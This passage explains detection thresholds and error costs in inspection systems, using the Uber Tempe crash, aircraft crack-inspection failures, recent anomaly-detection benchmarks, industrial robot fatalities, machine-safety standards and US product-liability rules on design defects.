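The base rate matters because it determines how likely a chip was before the camera took the picture. Let *p* be the base rate, and let *L* be the number of times more common the jar's score is among chipped jars than among sound ones. By Bayes' theorem, the rule becomes

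*L* > ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*F* ÷ *M*).

If 1 percent of jars are chipped, the first factor is 99. If the two errors cost the same, the machine should reject a jar only when its score is more than 99 times as common among chipped jars as among sound ones. If a miss costs 46 times as much as a false alarm, the score needs to be only a little over twice as common.

Engineers can estimate *p* and *L* from data. A false alarm costs roughly the price of a jar. But a miss can cut a customer's lip, and no measurement shows how many good jars a factory should throw away to prevent that. Moving the threshold from 95 to 99 percent would stop four more chipped jars per shift and waste 643 more sound ones, or about 160 for each chipped jar stopped. A manager who decides against the change has made a value judgement, even if it is recorded only as a number in the machine's settings. The factory pays for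 the false alarms, while customers bear much of the loss from misses unless they make a claim.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

The same trade-off can determine when a car brakes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's automated system was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

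The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The system switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using the record of her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

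Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second if a hazard called for very hard or abrupt braking, giving the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. When the second ended, the system calculated that it could not prevent the crash within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake fully just to make a collision less severe, so it began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

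Investigators found no broken part that could explain this. The system had reported no sensor failures, and technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. Uber's other cars of the same model used the same system, so any of them would also have waited one second. The system's failure to identify the woman correctly was a functional insufficiency, but its designers chose the delay deliberately when they decided which error to risk.

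The effect of the delay is harder to judge. By the time the system recognised the emergency, the braking it was allowed to use could not have prevented the collision. Braking at once would still have reduced the speed of the impact. A car braking at the system's limit loses about 16 mph every second, although the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that a standard car might have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

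The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. It accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, but found that the delay, combined with the decision not to brake when braking would only soften a crash, reduced safety. Uber's choice made sense only if the operator reliably caught what the car missed, yet the system didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber later phased out the delay.

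### How quality control proves a detector

A manufacturer that promises to catch 95 percent of defects needs evidence. Aircraft engineers have developed some of the strictest methods for producing it, because they need to know how large a crack must be before an inspector will reliably find it. The US Department of Defense's handbook on these methods is *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), better known as MIL-HDBK-1823A. According to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, it covers planning the experiment, making the flawed specimens and analysing the results, including the trade-off between detection and noise.

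The main result of a detection trial is a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a crack of each size. Engineers prepare specimens with cracks of known sizes, inspectors examine them, and the engineers fit the curve to the results. They then add a confidence bound to allow for the limited number of specimens. A common summary is the crack size at which the lower bound reaches 90 percent.

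The choice of specimens matters as much as their number. According to the damage-tolerance handbook on the AFGROW website, cracks that inspectors will almost certainly find or almost certainly miss provide very little information. A supplier who added a hundred huge cracks to a trial would barely improve the precision of the probability-of-detection curve.

A simpler method tests only one crack size. The US Air Force prefers the full curve, but the AFGROW handbook reports that NASA has used the single-size method to qualify its suppliers' inspections. As NASA describes it, the standard version requires 29 flawed specimens to show 90 percent detection with 95 percent confidence.

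The trial uses 29 specimens because that is the smallest number at which an inspector who finds no more than 90 percent of such cracks has less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. An inspector who finds exactly 90 percent has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of finding two in a row, a 0.052 chance of finding 28, and a 0.047 chance of finding 29. If the rules allow one miss, the trial needs 46 specimens.

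The 95 percent figure means that an inadequate inspector has at least a 95 percent chance of failing the test, not that an inspector who passes has a 95 percent chance of being adequate. Good inspectors often fail too, since someone who finds 95 percent of the cracks will get a perfect score only 23 percent of the time. A trial also has to include sound specimens, because otherwise an inspector who called every specimen cracked would always pass.

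The same reasoning gives a useful rule for failures in general. If a system goes through *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small failure rates, *p* is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A jar sorter that catches all 300 chipped jars in a test may therefore still miss 1 percent of chipped jars.

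Proving a very low failure rate therefore takes a lot of testing. Demonstrating the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure per million hours by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, which is 342 years for one machine or four months for a thousand. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Photographing one chipped jar 300 times doesn't count as 300 independent trials, and a system that makes no errors under bright lamps may still make them under dim ones.

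### Repeatability, drift and sampling

A repeatability study checks whether a detector gives the same result each time it inspects the same item. A factory might send the same 50 jars through a machine three times, then through a second machine of the same model, and count how often the result changes. A jar that arrives at a slightly different angle produces a different image and may get a different score. The jars whose results change are usually those with scores near the threshold. Consistent results don't prove that the machine is accurate, though, since it could pass the same chipped jar every time.

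Detectors also change after testing. Lamps fade, lenses collect dust, and vibration moves cameras. Engineers call the resulting gradual change in a machine's readings calibration drift. Suppose a fading lamp lowers every jar's score by half a standard deviation of either bell curve. In the 10,000-jar example, misses would rise from 5 to about 13, while false alarms would fall from 198 to about 53. The supervisor would see an emptier reject bin and might well think the machine had improved, since nobody sees the missed jars. A simple defence is to send a few jars with known chips down the line at the start of each shift.

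A buyer can use acceptance sampling, which means examining a random sample from each lot, to check the machine's work without testing the machine itself. Suppose the buyer checks 80 jars and accepts the lot if no more than two have chips. If only 1 percent of the jars in the lot are chipped, the buyer will reject it about 5 percent of the time, which is called the producer's risk. If 5 percent are chipped, the buyer will accept it about 23 percent of the time, which is called the consumer's risk.

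The producer's risk is that of a false alarm about a whole lot, and the consumer's risk is that of a miss. Changing the number of chipped jars allowed reduces one risk and increases the other. A bigger sample can reduce one while leaving the other about the same. If the buyer checks 200 jars and allows four chipped ones, the producer's risk stays near 5 percent but the consumer's risk falls below 3 percent. The two sides negotiate how much risk each should bear.

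### The missed crack on United Airlines flight 232

Human inspectors have the same trouble with rare defects. In July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight, disabling all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. The crew struggled to control the plane, and it crashed as they tried to land at Sioux City, Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died, according to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*.

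The disk broke because of a fatigue crack that had grown from a defect in the metal. United had inspected the disk in April 1988 with a fluorescent penetrant, a liquid that seeps into cracks and makes them glow under ultraviolet light. The NTSB concluded that the crack was by then about half an inch long and should have been easy to detect. Chemical traces of the kind found in penetrant were still on the crack's surface, so the liquid had entered the crack, but the inspector had missed it.

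The NTSB could not establish why the inspector missed the crack. The inspector may have prepared the disk badly, or not turned it enough to see the part hidden by the cable it hung from. Loose powder may have fallen from the cable and covered the crack. The NTSB also considered that the inspector may have given the central bore, where this crack was, only a quick look because they didn't expect to find anything there. Penetrant inspections of these disks often showed marks near the rim but rarely around the bore.

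The NTSB found that United had maintained the disk under a programme approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The programme depended on people who usually worked alone, with little supervision and hardly any second checks. The NTSB therefore gave the probable cause as "inadequate consideration given to human factors limitations" in United's inspection and quality control procedures, rather than one inspector's carelessness. It asked the FAA to support automated inspection and to encourage a "second set of eyes" for critical parts. It also faulted the aircraft's design, because Douglas, the manufacturer, should have protected the hydraulics better against flying engine debris.

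A similar miss preceded the 1996 engine failure on Delta Air Lines flight 1288, in which the engine broke apart. The Flight Safety Foundation (1998) reports that Delta's penetrant inspection had failed to detect a detectable crack. In its analysis, the NTSB discussed how inspectors become less vigilant when they have little expectation of finding a crack. Telling inspectors to try harder doesn't change how rarely cracks turn up. A camera doesn't become less reliable because defects are rare, which is a good argument for automation, provided that the camera can see the defect.

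### Learned inspection in 2025 and 2026

Many of the inspection systems that researchers study learn only from pictures of good products, because defects are rare and nobody can foresee all of them. They score a new picture by how much it differs from the good ones. Researchers long compared such systems on MVTec AD, a 2019 collection of pictures of 15 products and materials, but the best now score almost perfectly on it. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor with more than 8,000 pictures in eight scenarios, including transparent and overlapping objects, extremely small defects and changes in lighting.

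The same method can perform very differently on the two collections. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) tested one leading method by AUROC, the chance that a random defective item scores higher than a random sound one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The method scored 99.7 percent on the old collection and 63.4 percent on the new one, even after retraining on the new products. The lower score understates what the method can do, because Liang and Osorio Rivera kept the default settings and shrank the pictures. Still, anyone who bought a system based on its score on the old collection could be badly disappointed.

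Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, report better results from a method tuned for the new benchmark. It stores features of good products and measures how far each part of a new picture is from its nearest match. Its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 percent, vary greatly by product:

| Product | Same lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 88.5% | 86.1% |
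| Rice | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Walnuts | 70.9% | 68.8% |
| Fruit jelly | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| Vials | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Sheet metal | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Wall plugs | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| Cans | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Mean | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The best entry in the previous year's competition averaged 53.8 percent in familiar lighting, so progress is steady but not dramatic. Cans are an extreme case, and Roming and colleagues note that some defects on them are barely visible to the human eye.

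The 57 percent is an F1 score that counts pixels, so a program can flag the right item and still lose points for outlining the flaw badly. It doesn't mean that the system misses 43 percent of defective products. F1 also gives misses and false alarms equal weight. If the jar factory used F1 to choose its threshold, counting whole jars, the setting that catches 80 percent of chipped jars would score 80 percent. The setting that catches 95 percent would score only 48 percent, because of its many false alarms. The factory would therefore choose the first setting, even though it misses four times as many chipped jars.

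The threshold in *SuperADD* doesn't account for the consequences of errors either. Roming and colleagues took the 95th percentile of the scores from a set of defect-free images and multiplied it by a factor between 1.3 and 1.5, which worked well in their experiments. That makes sense for a benchmark, where no customer receives a defective product, but a factory would still have to decide how bad a miss is.

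Changes in lighting used to reduce performance much more. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one earlier method's score for locating defects fell by 51.1 percent when the lighting varied. Roming and colleagues randomly brightened or darkened their training images, and lost only about three percentage points on average. For most of these products, the defects themselves are now harder to handle than changes in lighting.

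But a system that ranks products well can still fail if its threshold no longer suits the pictures it receives. Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, set a threshold that rejected 5 percent of good bottles, then added artificial noise to the pictures. The system rejected every good bottle. A filter designed to remove the effect of the noise brought false alarms back to 5 percent. This test covered only one product and used artificial noise, and Muhamath had developed the filter on the same bottles. On four other products, the filter made detection worse because it also removed some of the evidence of real defects. Average AUROC on clean pictures fell from 98.9 to 91.3 percent.

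Muhamath also tested the filter on photographs of aircraft engine blades, where the lighting and camera angle really had changed. The average AUROC rose from 67.8 to 72.9 percent, but the AUROC for one of the four defect types fell from 88.9 to 78.0 percent. A factory that installed the filter because of the higher average would have become worse at finding that type of defect.

New products are hard to inspect automatically because a factory may have few pictures of them. A model trained on both images and text can help by comparing a product with a single defect-free example. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Before You Decide*, had such a model examine the whole picture and then zoom in on suspicious areas before giving a final answer. A closer look can reveal a scratch the model missed, or show that an odd patch is normal. Their method raised a small open model's average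 accuracy on seven inspection tasks from 74.5 to 81.4 percent.

Those tasks were multiple-choice questions, and only some asked whether a product was defective. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticizes the benchmark because real inspectors don't get a list of possible answers. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of inspection methods, calls such models promising but warns that matching pictures with words isn't enough to locate a defect precisely. The results of the *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (2026) also suggest that locating defects is hard. The top three teams in its detection contest scored at least 0.99 out of 1 for screening, but no more than 0.63 for location.

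### One wrong result and an excessive error rate

Suppose the jar sorter's specification requires it to catch at least 95 percent of chipped jars. A machine that exactly meets the specification will miss about five of every hundred chipped jars. If a customer cuts a lip on one of them, the sorter's failure has harmed the customer, but the miss isn't evidence that the sorter malfunctioned.

Seven misses in a hundred wouldn't prove much either, since a machine that barely meets the specification would miss seven or more about 23 percent of the time. It would miss ten or more only about 3 percent of the time, so ten misses are good evidence that the machine doesn't meet the specification. The factory should then look for a cause, such as a faded lamp or a new type of glass.

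An investigator can sometimes learn more from a single error by finding out how it happened. One crash in Tempe could not show how often Uber's cars would hit pedestrians. But the car's data and Uber's explanation revealed a rule that would delay braking in every emergency of the same kind, and the NTSB criticized that rule on the basis of the one crash.

An acceptable average can also hide a serious flaw. Suppose one in twenty chipped jars is made of green glass, and the machine misses all of those and catches all the rest. It catches 95 percent overall and meets its specification, but it offers no protection to people who buy green jars. The remedy is to specify a separate limit for each kind of glass and retrain the program to meet those limits.

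## Industrial robot accidents and the safeguards that were missing

The jar sorter checks for the thing that can hurt someone, but many industrial robots have sensors only for the next box or part. These robots cannot detect a person standing in the wrong place, so the failure is not one of misclassification.

### The death at Goseong

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of bell peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check this one's sensor. The arm gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

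An Associated Press report, Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death at a vegetable packing*, quotes an unnamed police official who said the robot had clearly not confused a human with a box. Its sensors were designed to identify boxes, and security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. The news had initially spread as a case of mistaken identity. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had apparently failed to tell the man from the boxes.

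These were early statements. Police thought human error more likely than a problem with the machine, but they were still checking it for technical defects. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death after confusing him with box* reported that sensor problems had delayed the robot's test run by two days, which gave some reason to suspect the sensor.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If the robot misidentified the man as a box, its sensor gave a wrong reading, and a better sensor might have saved him. If the sensor detected the box he was carrying, the reading was correct, and a sensor that was more accurate at detecting boxes would not have helped. In that case, an identical robot would have done the same thing, which suggests a design failure unless he had bypassed a safeguard that would have stopped the arm. In their statements, the police didn't say whether the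 robot had a fence, or whether opening it would have cut the power.

A similar death in Western Australia had a clearer explanation. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), a machine operator at a fertiliser factory accidentally set off a light sensor, and the arm of a palletising robot trapped him against steel rollers. Someone had added a gate to the perimeter fence after the robot entered service. The fence had a gap that let people squeeze through without triggering any safety device, and the robot still had power when the operator went in.

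### Flat Rock, Akashi and Ionia

The first robot-related death in the United States occurred in 1979 at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Robert Williams had climbed into a storage rack to fetch castings by hand when the arm of an automated retrieval system struck him. Layne (2023) notes in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* that the robot kept working and that nobody found him for 30 minutes. The system counted its castings but could not detect a person in the rack. Williams's family sued the manufacturer, a unit of Litton Industries, and in 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million, accepting their argument that the system lacked adequate safety measures.

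Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker, died at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, in July 1981. The robot he went to check stood behind a fence that would have cut the robot's power if opened, but Urada climbed over it. He then seems to have restarted the robot by accident, and its arm pushed him into a gear-cutting machine. The interlock, which linked the fence to the power supply, could detect an open fence but not a person inside a closed one. Accounts of the official inquiry attribute the death mainly to Urada's actions.

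The death of Wanda Holbrook in July 2015 is much better documented because her husband sued. Holbrook, 57, maintained welding robots at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan plant that made trailer hitches. The main account is *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), in which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan ruled on whether parts of the lawsuit could go ahead.

Three of the line's six zones matter here. A robot in zone 130 placed hitches in holders, called fixtures, in zone 140. Other robots welded the hitches there, and a robot in zone 150 took them out. Sliding walls between the zones dropped partway to let the parts through. Before entering a zone, a technician had to press a button at its door to stop the robots in that zone and raise its walls. The other zones kept running.

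On the day of the accident, the robot from zone 150 reached into zone 140 for a misaligned hitch, failed to pick it up, and stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 through its door. She had to work from zone 140 to free the arm, and the procedure required her to leave and enter that zone through its own door. She climbed over the lowered wall instead, so zone 140 kept its power and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed down. Sensors in zone 140 then appear to have reported that a fixture was empty when it held a hitch. A robot from zone 130 brought in another hitch and crushed her head.

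The robots used those sensors to check whether a fixture was free for a new part. A four-millimetre shift in a hitch was enough to make a full fixture register as empty. This error might ordinarily have damaged a part, but that day it sent a robot towards a person whom no sensor could detect.

Stopping zone 150 normally raised its walls, but the wall Holbrook climbed couldn't rise because the stuck arm was lying across it. The safeguard was therefore unavailable in the same situation that gave a technician a reason to cross.

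A second safeguard may have failed. According to Michigan State University's *Case 404*, a summary of the accident, the programming was supposed to keep the robots on either side from being in the middle zone at the same time. The summary's account is that the robot that killed Holbrook came in while the other was still there. But the court thought it more likely that she had already moved the other robot out of the way.

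State inspectors cited her employer for one serious violation because workers had not used lockout, which means locking a machine so that it cannot restart while someone is inside. CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot* reported a proposed fine of $7,000. Her husband's lawsuit was mainly against Prodomax, the integrator, a company that builds a working line from robots it buys elsewhere. In 2021 the court allowed his product liability claims against Prodomax to continue but did not decide whether the design was defective.

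Workplace inspectors mostly have power over employers, and workers' compensation law usually prevents a family from suing the employer, so these outcomes don't show that the inspectors blamed the employer and the court blamed the integrator. A family that wants more than compensation payments has to sue whoever designed or built the machine. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan explained Michigan's limit on suing employers in an earlier opinion, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (November 2020).

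### What the injury and fatality counts show

Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. Layne searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker.

At least 24 of the 41 deaths (59 percent) occurred during maintenance. The descriptions specify the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. People therefore often enter a robot's workspace because something has already gone wrong, and the robot may then be stopped but ready to move again.

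Layne treats 59 percent as a minimum because many descriptions were too short to mention maintenance. The share was 42 percent in the first half of the period and 73 percent in the second, but fuller descriptions could explain some or all of that increase. He also thinks the keyword search missed some deaths. He had no data on the hours people spent maintaining robots, so he could not calculate the risk per hour.

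In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) analysed 77 serious-injury incidents that employers had reported to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, from 2015 to 2022. They looked for patterns in the tasks, the events that led to each injury and the contributing factors. They recommend measures to reduce finger amputations, as well as guards and sensors that can detect individual limbs, since a sensor that detects someone walking through a gate may not detect a hand reaching past it. They also ask for more detailed reports. The federal database leaves out workplaces under state inspectorates, including most workplaces in Michigan, where Williams and Holbrook died.

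Crushing is much less prominent in the newest large count. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible cases, which left 1,076 claims. About 85 percent of the claims involved medical care only or no more than a week off work. A fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and a tenth were for falls. In 19 percent of the claims, the robot had no power.

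Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. For more than half of the claims, they could not tell whether the robot was inside a cage, so the data are a weak test of whether guards work.

Only one of the 1,076 claims was for a death, but Layne found six deaths in Ohio over a longer period that mostly overlaps with this one. The biggest collection of robot injury claims can therefore miss many deaths. This may be partly because most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves and don't appear in the claims data, and at least 29 of the 41 deaths Layne found were at companies with more than 100 employees.

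*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea that injured operators from 2009 to 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

### What the safety standards require

ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery, ranks protective measures. Designers should first remove hazards or reduce them through the design itself, then use guards and protective devices against the hazards that remain. Warnings and instructions come last, for any remaining risk, because a warning works only if people read it, remember it and obey it every time.

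The designer of a robot like the one at Goseong could start by placing the sensor where a technician can test it from outside the arm's reach. A fence with an interlocked gate would protect people who still had to go near the arm. A sign telling them to switch off the power would also help, but it would not adequately replace either measure.

Designers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO 12100 defines as use the designer did not intend but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Such behaviour includes taking shortcuts, acting on reflex and trying to keep a machine running. A designer who expects technicians to climb a low wall can't satisfy the standard just by forbidding it in the manual.

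ISO 10218 applies these principles to industrial robots. One part covers the robot itself, and the other covers the complete installation, which is usually the integrator's job. The 2025 edition describes the required safety functions in more detail than the 2011 edition. It also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on how hard a robot may press or strike someone, and adds cybersecurity requirements. All five deaths described above happened before the 2025 edition was published, so it can show current good practice but not what the rules required of Prodomax or Litton.

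The standards also distinguish between safety sensors, which protect people, and ordinary production sensors. A production sensor, such as one that detects boxes, signals when there is work to do. If it fails, the usual result is a stoppage or a damaged product. Engineers design a safety sensor to stop the machine both when it detects someone and when the sensor itself develops a dangerous fault. IEC 61496, the standard for light curtains and laser scanners, includes tests with objects of a specified size. For example, a scanner meant to detect legs typically has to detect a very dark cylinder 70 millimetres wide.

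Most safety sensors don't distinguish people from objects either, so they stop the machine for anything large enough. Designers accept the false alarms to avoid missing a person. This causes trouble on a palletising line, where full pallets have to pass through the light curtain. Engineers often solve it by muting the curtain for a few seconds as each pallet leaves, but they then have to make sure a person can't walk in beside the pallet.

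A safety sensor also needs the right settings. OSHA (2014) cited the manufacturer Ventra Belvidere after a device meant to detect people in a machine was set incorrectly. The machine, which was not a robot, could start its cycle while an employee was reaching into it.

Even a sensor that detects everyone has to be far enough away for the machine to stop in time. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance, which in its 2010 edition is

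*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *C*.

*K* is the speed at which a person approaches, and *T* is the time from detection until the dangerous movement has stopped. *C* is an allowance for how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them. The standard uses 1.6 metres per second for walking. If the robot takes half a second to stop, a person can walk 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in that time.

The allowance can add even more than that. A light curtain that picks up objects 30 millimetres wide will detect a hand almost at once. A scanner at floor level detects only legs, and the person's arms may already be well ahead of them.

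| Sensor | Stopping time | Walking distance | Allowance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain, 30 mm | 0.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.13 m | 0.93 m |
| Light curtain, 30 mm | 0.7 s | 1.12 m | 0.13 m | 1.25 m |
| Floor-level scanner | 0.5 s | 0.80 m | 1.20 m | 2.00 m |
| Floor-level scanner | 0.7 s | 1.12 m | 1.20 m | 2.32 m |

The 2024 edition divides the allowances differently and adds a term for factors such as measurement error. Under either edition, a distance that was adequate at installation can become too short as the robot's brakes wear. If its stopping time rises from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, the sensor needs to be 32 centimetres further away.

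More fundamentally, the rule only protects someone who approaches a moving robot from outside the cell, and Williams, Urada and Holbrook were already inside when a robot moved towards them. Protecting people inside requires a sensor that covers the inside of the cell, or a lock that keeps the power off until everyone has left.

### Testing the phrase "worker error"

Holbrook's husband did not dispute that she had misused the line. Alexander and Stegmaier, two lawyers writing on a blog for product liability defendants, describe the lawsuit as an attempt to impose liability for software that failed to protect Holbrook from "her own irresponsible actions". They go too far when they write that none of the safety measures were active. The court's opinion records that she had powered down zone 150, though she made the mistake of not powering down zone 140 as well.

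Her employer, Ventra Ionia, had a mandatory lockout procedure that she hadn't followed. It stopped paying workers' compensation in 2016, arguing that she had acted outside the scope of her employment, and later settled with her husband for $125,000. But the state's citation refers to workers entering the cells for several kinds of minor adjustment and regular maintenance. This suggests that inspectors saw a problem with lockout that went beyond her case.

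Prodomax argued that it had expected workers to follow the safety rules, that it had received no reports of anyone climbing the walls, and that nobody could have expected Holbrook to do something so dangerous. The judge rejected these arguments because Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the lowered walls were there to stop people crossing between zones, so the company had foreseen the shortcut. At the point in question, the wall stood only 37 inches (94 centimetres) above a raised platform, which is about waist height.

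Prodomax's best argument was that no designer can fully guard against a user determined to get around the safety devices. The judge accepted that this might be true, and that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect, but those points belonged to a different legal defence. There is also a practical case for stopping one zone at a time, because a line that shuts down completely whenever someone opens a door loses production, and workers may start bypassing a safeguard that interrupts them too often. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, calls for designs that reduce the incentive to bypass them.

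Within hours of Holbrook's death, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening any one door would stop all three zones. Holbrook had entered zone 150 through its door, so with the new program the robot in zone 130 would have stopped before she reached the wall, and she would probably have survived the same shortcut. The change required only programming, though it may have looked harder beforehand to designers who had to consider output.

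"Worker error" therefore explains only part of what happened to Holbrook. The earlier test for a design failure, which replaces the machine with an identical one, can also be applied to the worker. Another competent technician, faced with a stuck arm, a waist-high wall and a longer route through two doors, might well have climbed over too. Layne's figures suggest that clearing jams and troubleshooting are common reasons for being near a robot, so a designer should expect people to enter for them. If people can foreseeably get in while a robot is able to move, ISO 12100 makes the designer responsible for solving that problem, even if the worker broke a rule. HSE's study of control systems likewise traced most incidents to specification and design.

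The employer can also be at fault, because it controls training, supervision and the locks. In July 2026 a Queensland court sentenced a food packaging manufacturer after a robotic arm reactivated and broke three of a worker's ribs. The company pleaded guilty to failing in its safety duty (Queensland Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor, 2026). An employer's failure to isolate a robot and an integrator's failure to guard it can both contribute to the same injury.

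Not every entry into a robot's enclosure is a design failure. If a worker cuts the lock off a full-height fence and tapes down the interlock switch so that the robot will run with the gate open, the guard would have stopped almost anyone else. The designer might still ask why the worker did it, because if the robot has to be running for someone to clear a routine jam, the design gives people a reason to defeat the guard.

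## How product liability law decides that a design is defective

An engineer can call an accident a design failure once it is clear that an identical machine would also have caused it. A court needs more before it makes the manufacturer pay, because people also get hurt by products that aren't defective. Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, mentions a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop when there was no reason to suspect a defect in the car.

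In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, so it varies across the country. Many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a 1998 summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. It divides product defects into three kinds: manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings.

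### Three ways to sue over one accident

Suppose a driverless forklift in a warehouse uses a camera and a trained program to detect people, and stops when it detects one. A visitor from a nearby foundry walks into the aisle in a silver heat-resistant coat with a hood. The training pictures included nobody dressed like that. The program doesn't detect her, and the forklift hits her. Every forklift of this model runs the same program, and tests show that any of them would have failed to detect her.

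A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. The manufacturer is then liable even if it took all possible care, so this is the most attractive claim for an injured person. The visitor would have a strong case if a loose bracket had tilted the camera on this one forklift, but the forklift is identical to all the others.

Her lawyer could argue that the intended design was a forklift that stops for people, and that this one didn't. The two engineers had the same dispute about the misjudged jar. If courts accepted the lawyer's argument, every harmful miss would be a manufacturing defect, and the company would in effect insure the public against all of its detector's errors. Courts usually compare the product with its plans or with other units from the same line, and her claim fails under that comparison.

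A mistake in preparing the training data would be harder to classify. Suppose the company told its annotators to label everyone in the pictures as a person, and they labelled some people in bulky coats as pallets. The annotators failed to carry out the plan, as a careless worker on an assembly line might, but their mistake went into every copy of the program. A lawyer could reasonably argue that this was either a manufacturing defect or a design defect.

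A claim about warnings depends on whether reasonable instructions would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For example, the manual could have told the warehouse to give every visitor an orange vest. The *Restatement*'s commentary doesn't let a manufacturer substitute a warning for a safer design it could reasonably have adopted, which is close to the order of priorities in ISO 12100. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the *Restatement*, now think lawyers have made too much of the difference between design and warning claims. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they would require anyone suing over a warning to propose a better one.

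### Finding a reasonable alternative design

Under the *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This is the volume's most disputed rule. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* explains that critics object because the rule apparently requires the injured person to prove a reasonable alternative design, instead of treating it as one kind of evidence.

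The forklift accident looks like a design question because people chose the camera, the training pictures and the threshold, and a new forklift of the same model would also have hit the visitor. The visitor might propose adding a laser scanner that stops the forklift for any large object in its path, whether or not the program recognises a person. If the scanner costs $600 and the company sold 5,000 forklifts, the total cost is $3 million. If the scanners would have prevented 12 serious injuries over the forklifts' working lives, that is $250,000 per injury, and a jury might well call the change reasonable. If they would have prevented only one, the company has a much better defence. The company could also point to false alarms, since the scanner would stop the forklift for stray pallets.

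A retrained program can fail the test even if it would have prevented the injury. Suppose the original program misses 20 of every 100,000 people, five of whom are wearing silver coats. A retrained version detects everyone in a silver coat but misses 22 people who aren't wearing one. It would have saved the visitor, but it is more dangerous overall. Under the *Restatement*'s commentary, an alternative isn't good enough if it would have prevented this injury but introduced other dangers that are equal or greater. An expert would therefore have to test the new program on people in general, not just on those in silver coats.

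The company might object that no better model existed when it sold the forklift. Under this test, that defense normally succeeds if nobody could have built a safer one at a sensible price. But according to the commentary, a jury may find a design defective even if no manufacturer had adopted the alternative, as long as there is expert evidence that it was practical. The alternative doesn't have to be a better program either, since a scanner or a lower speed limit might have been enough.

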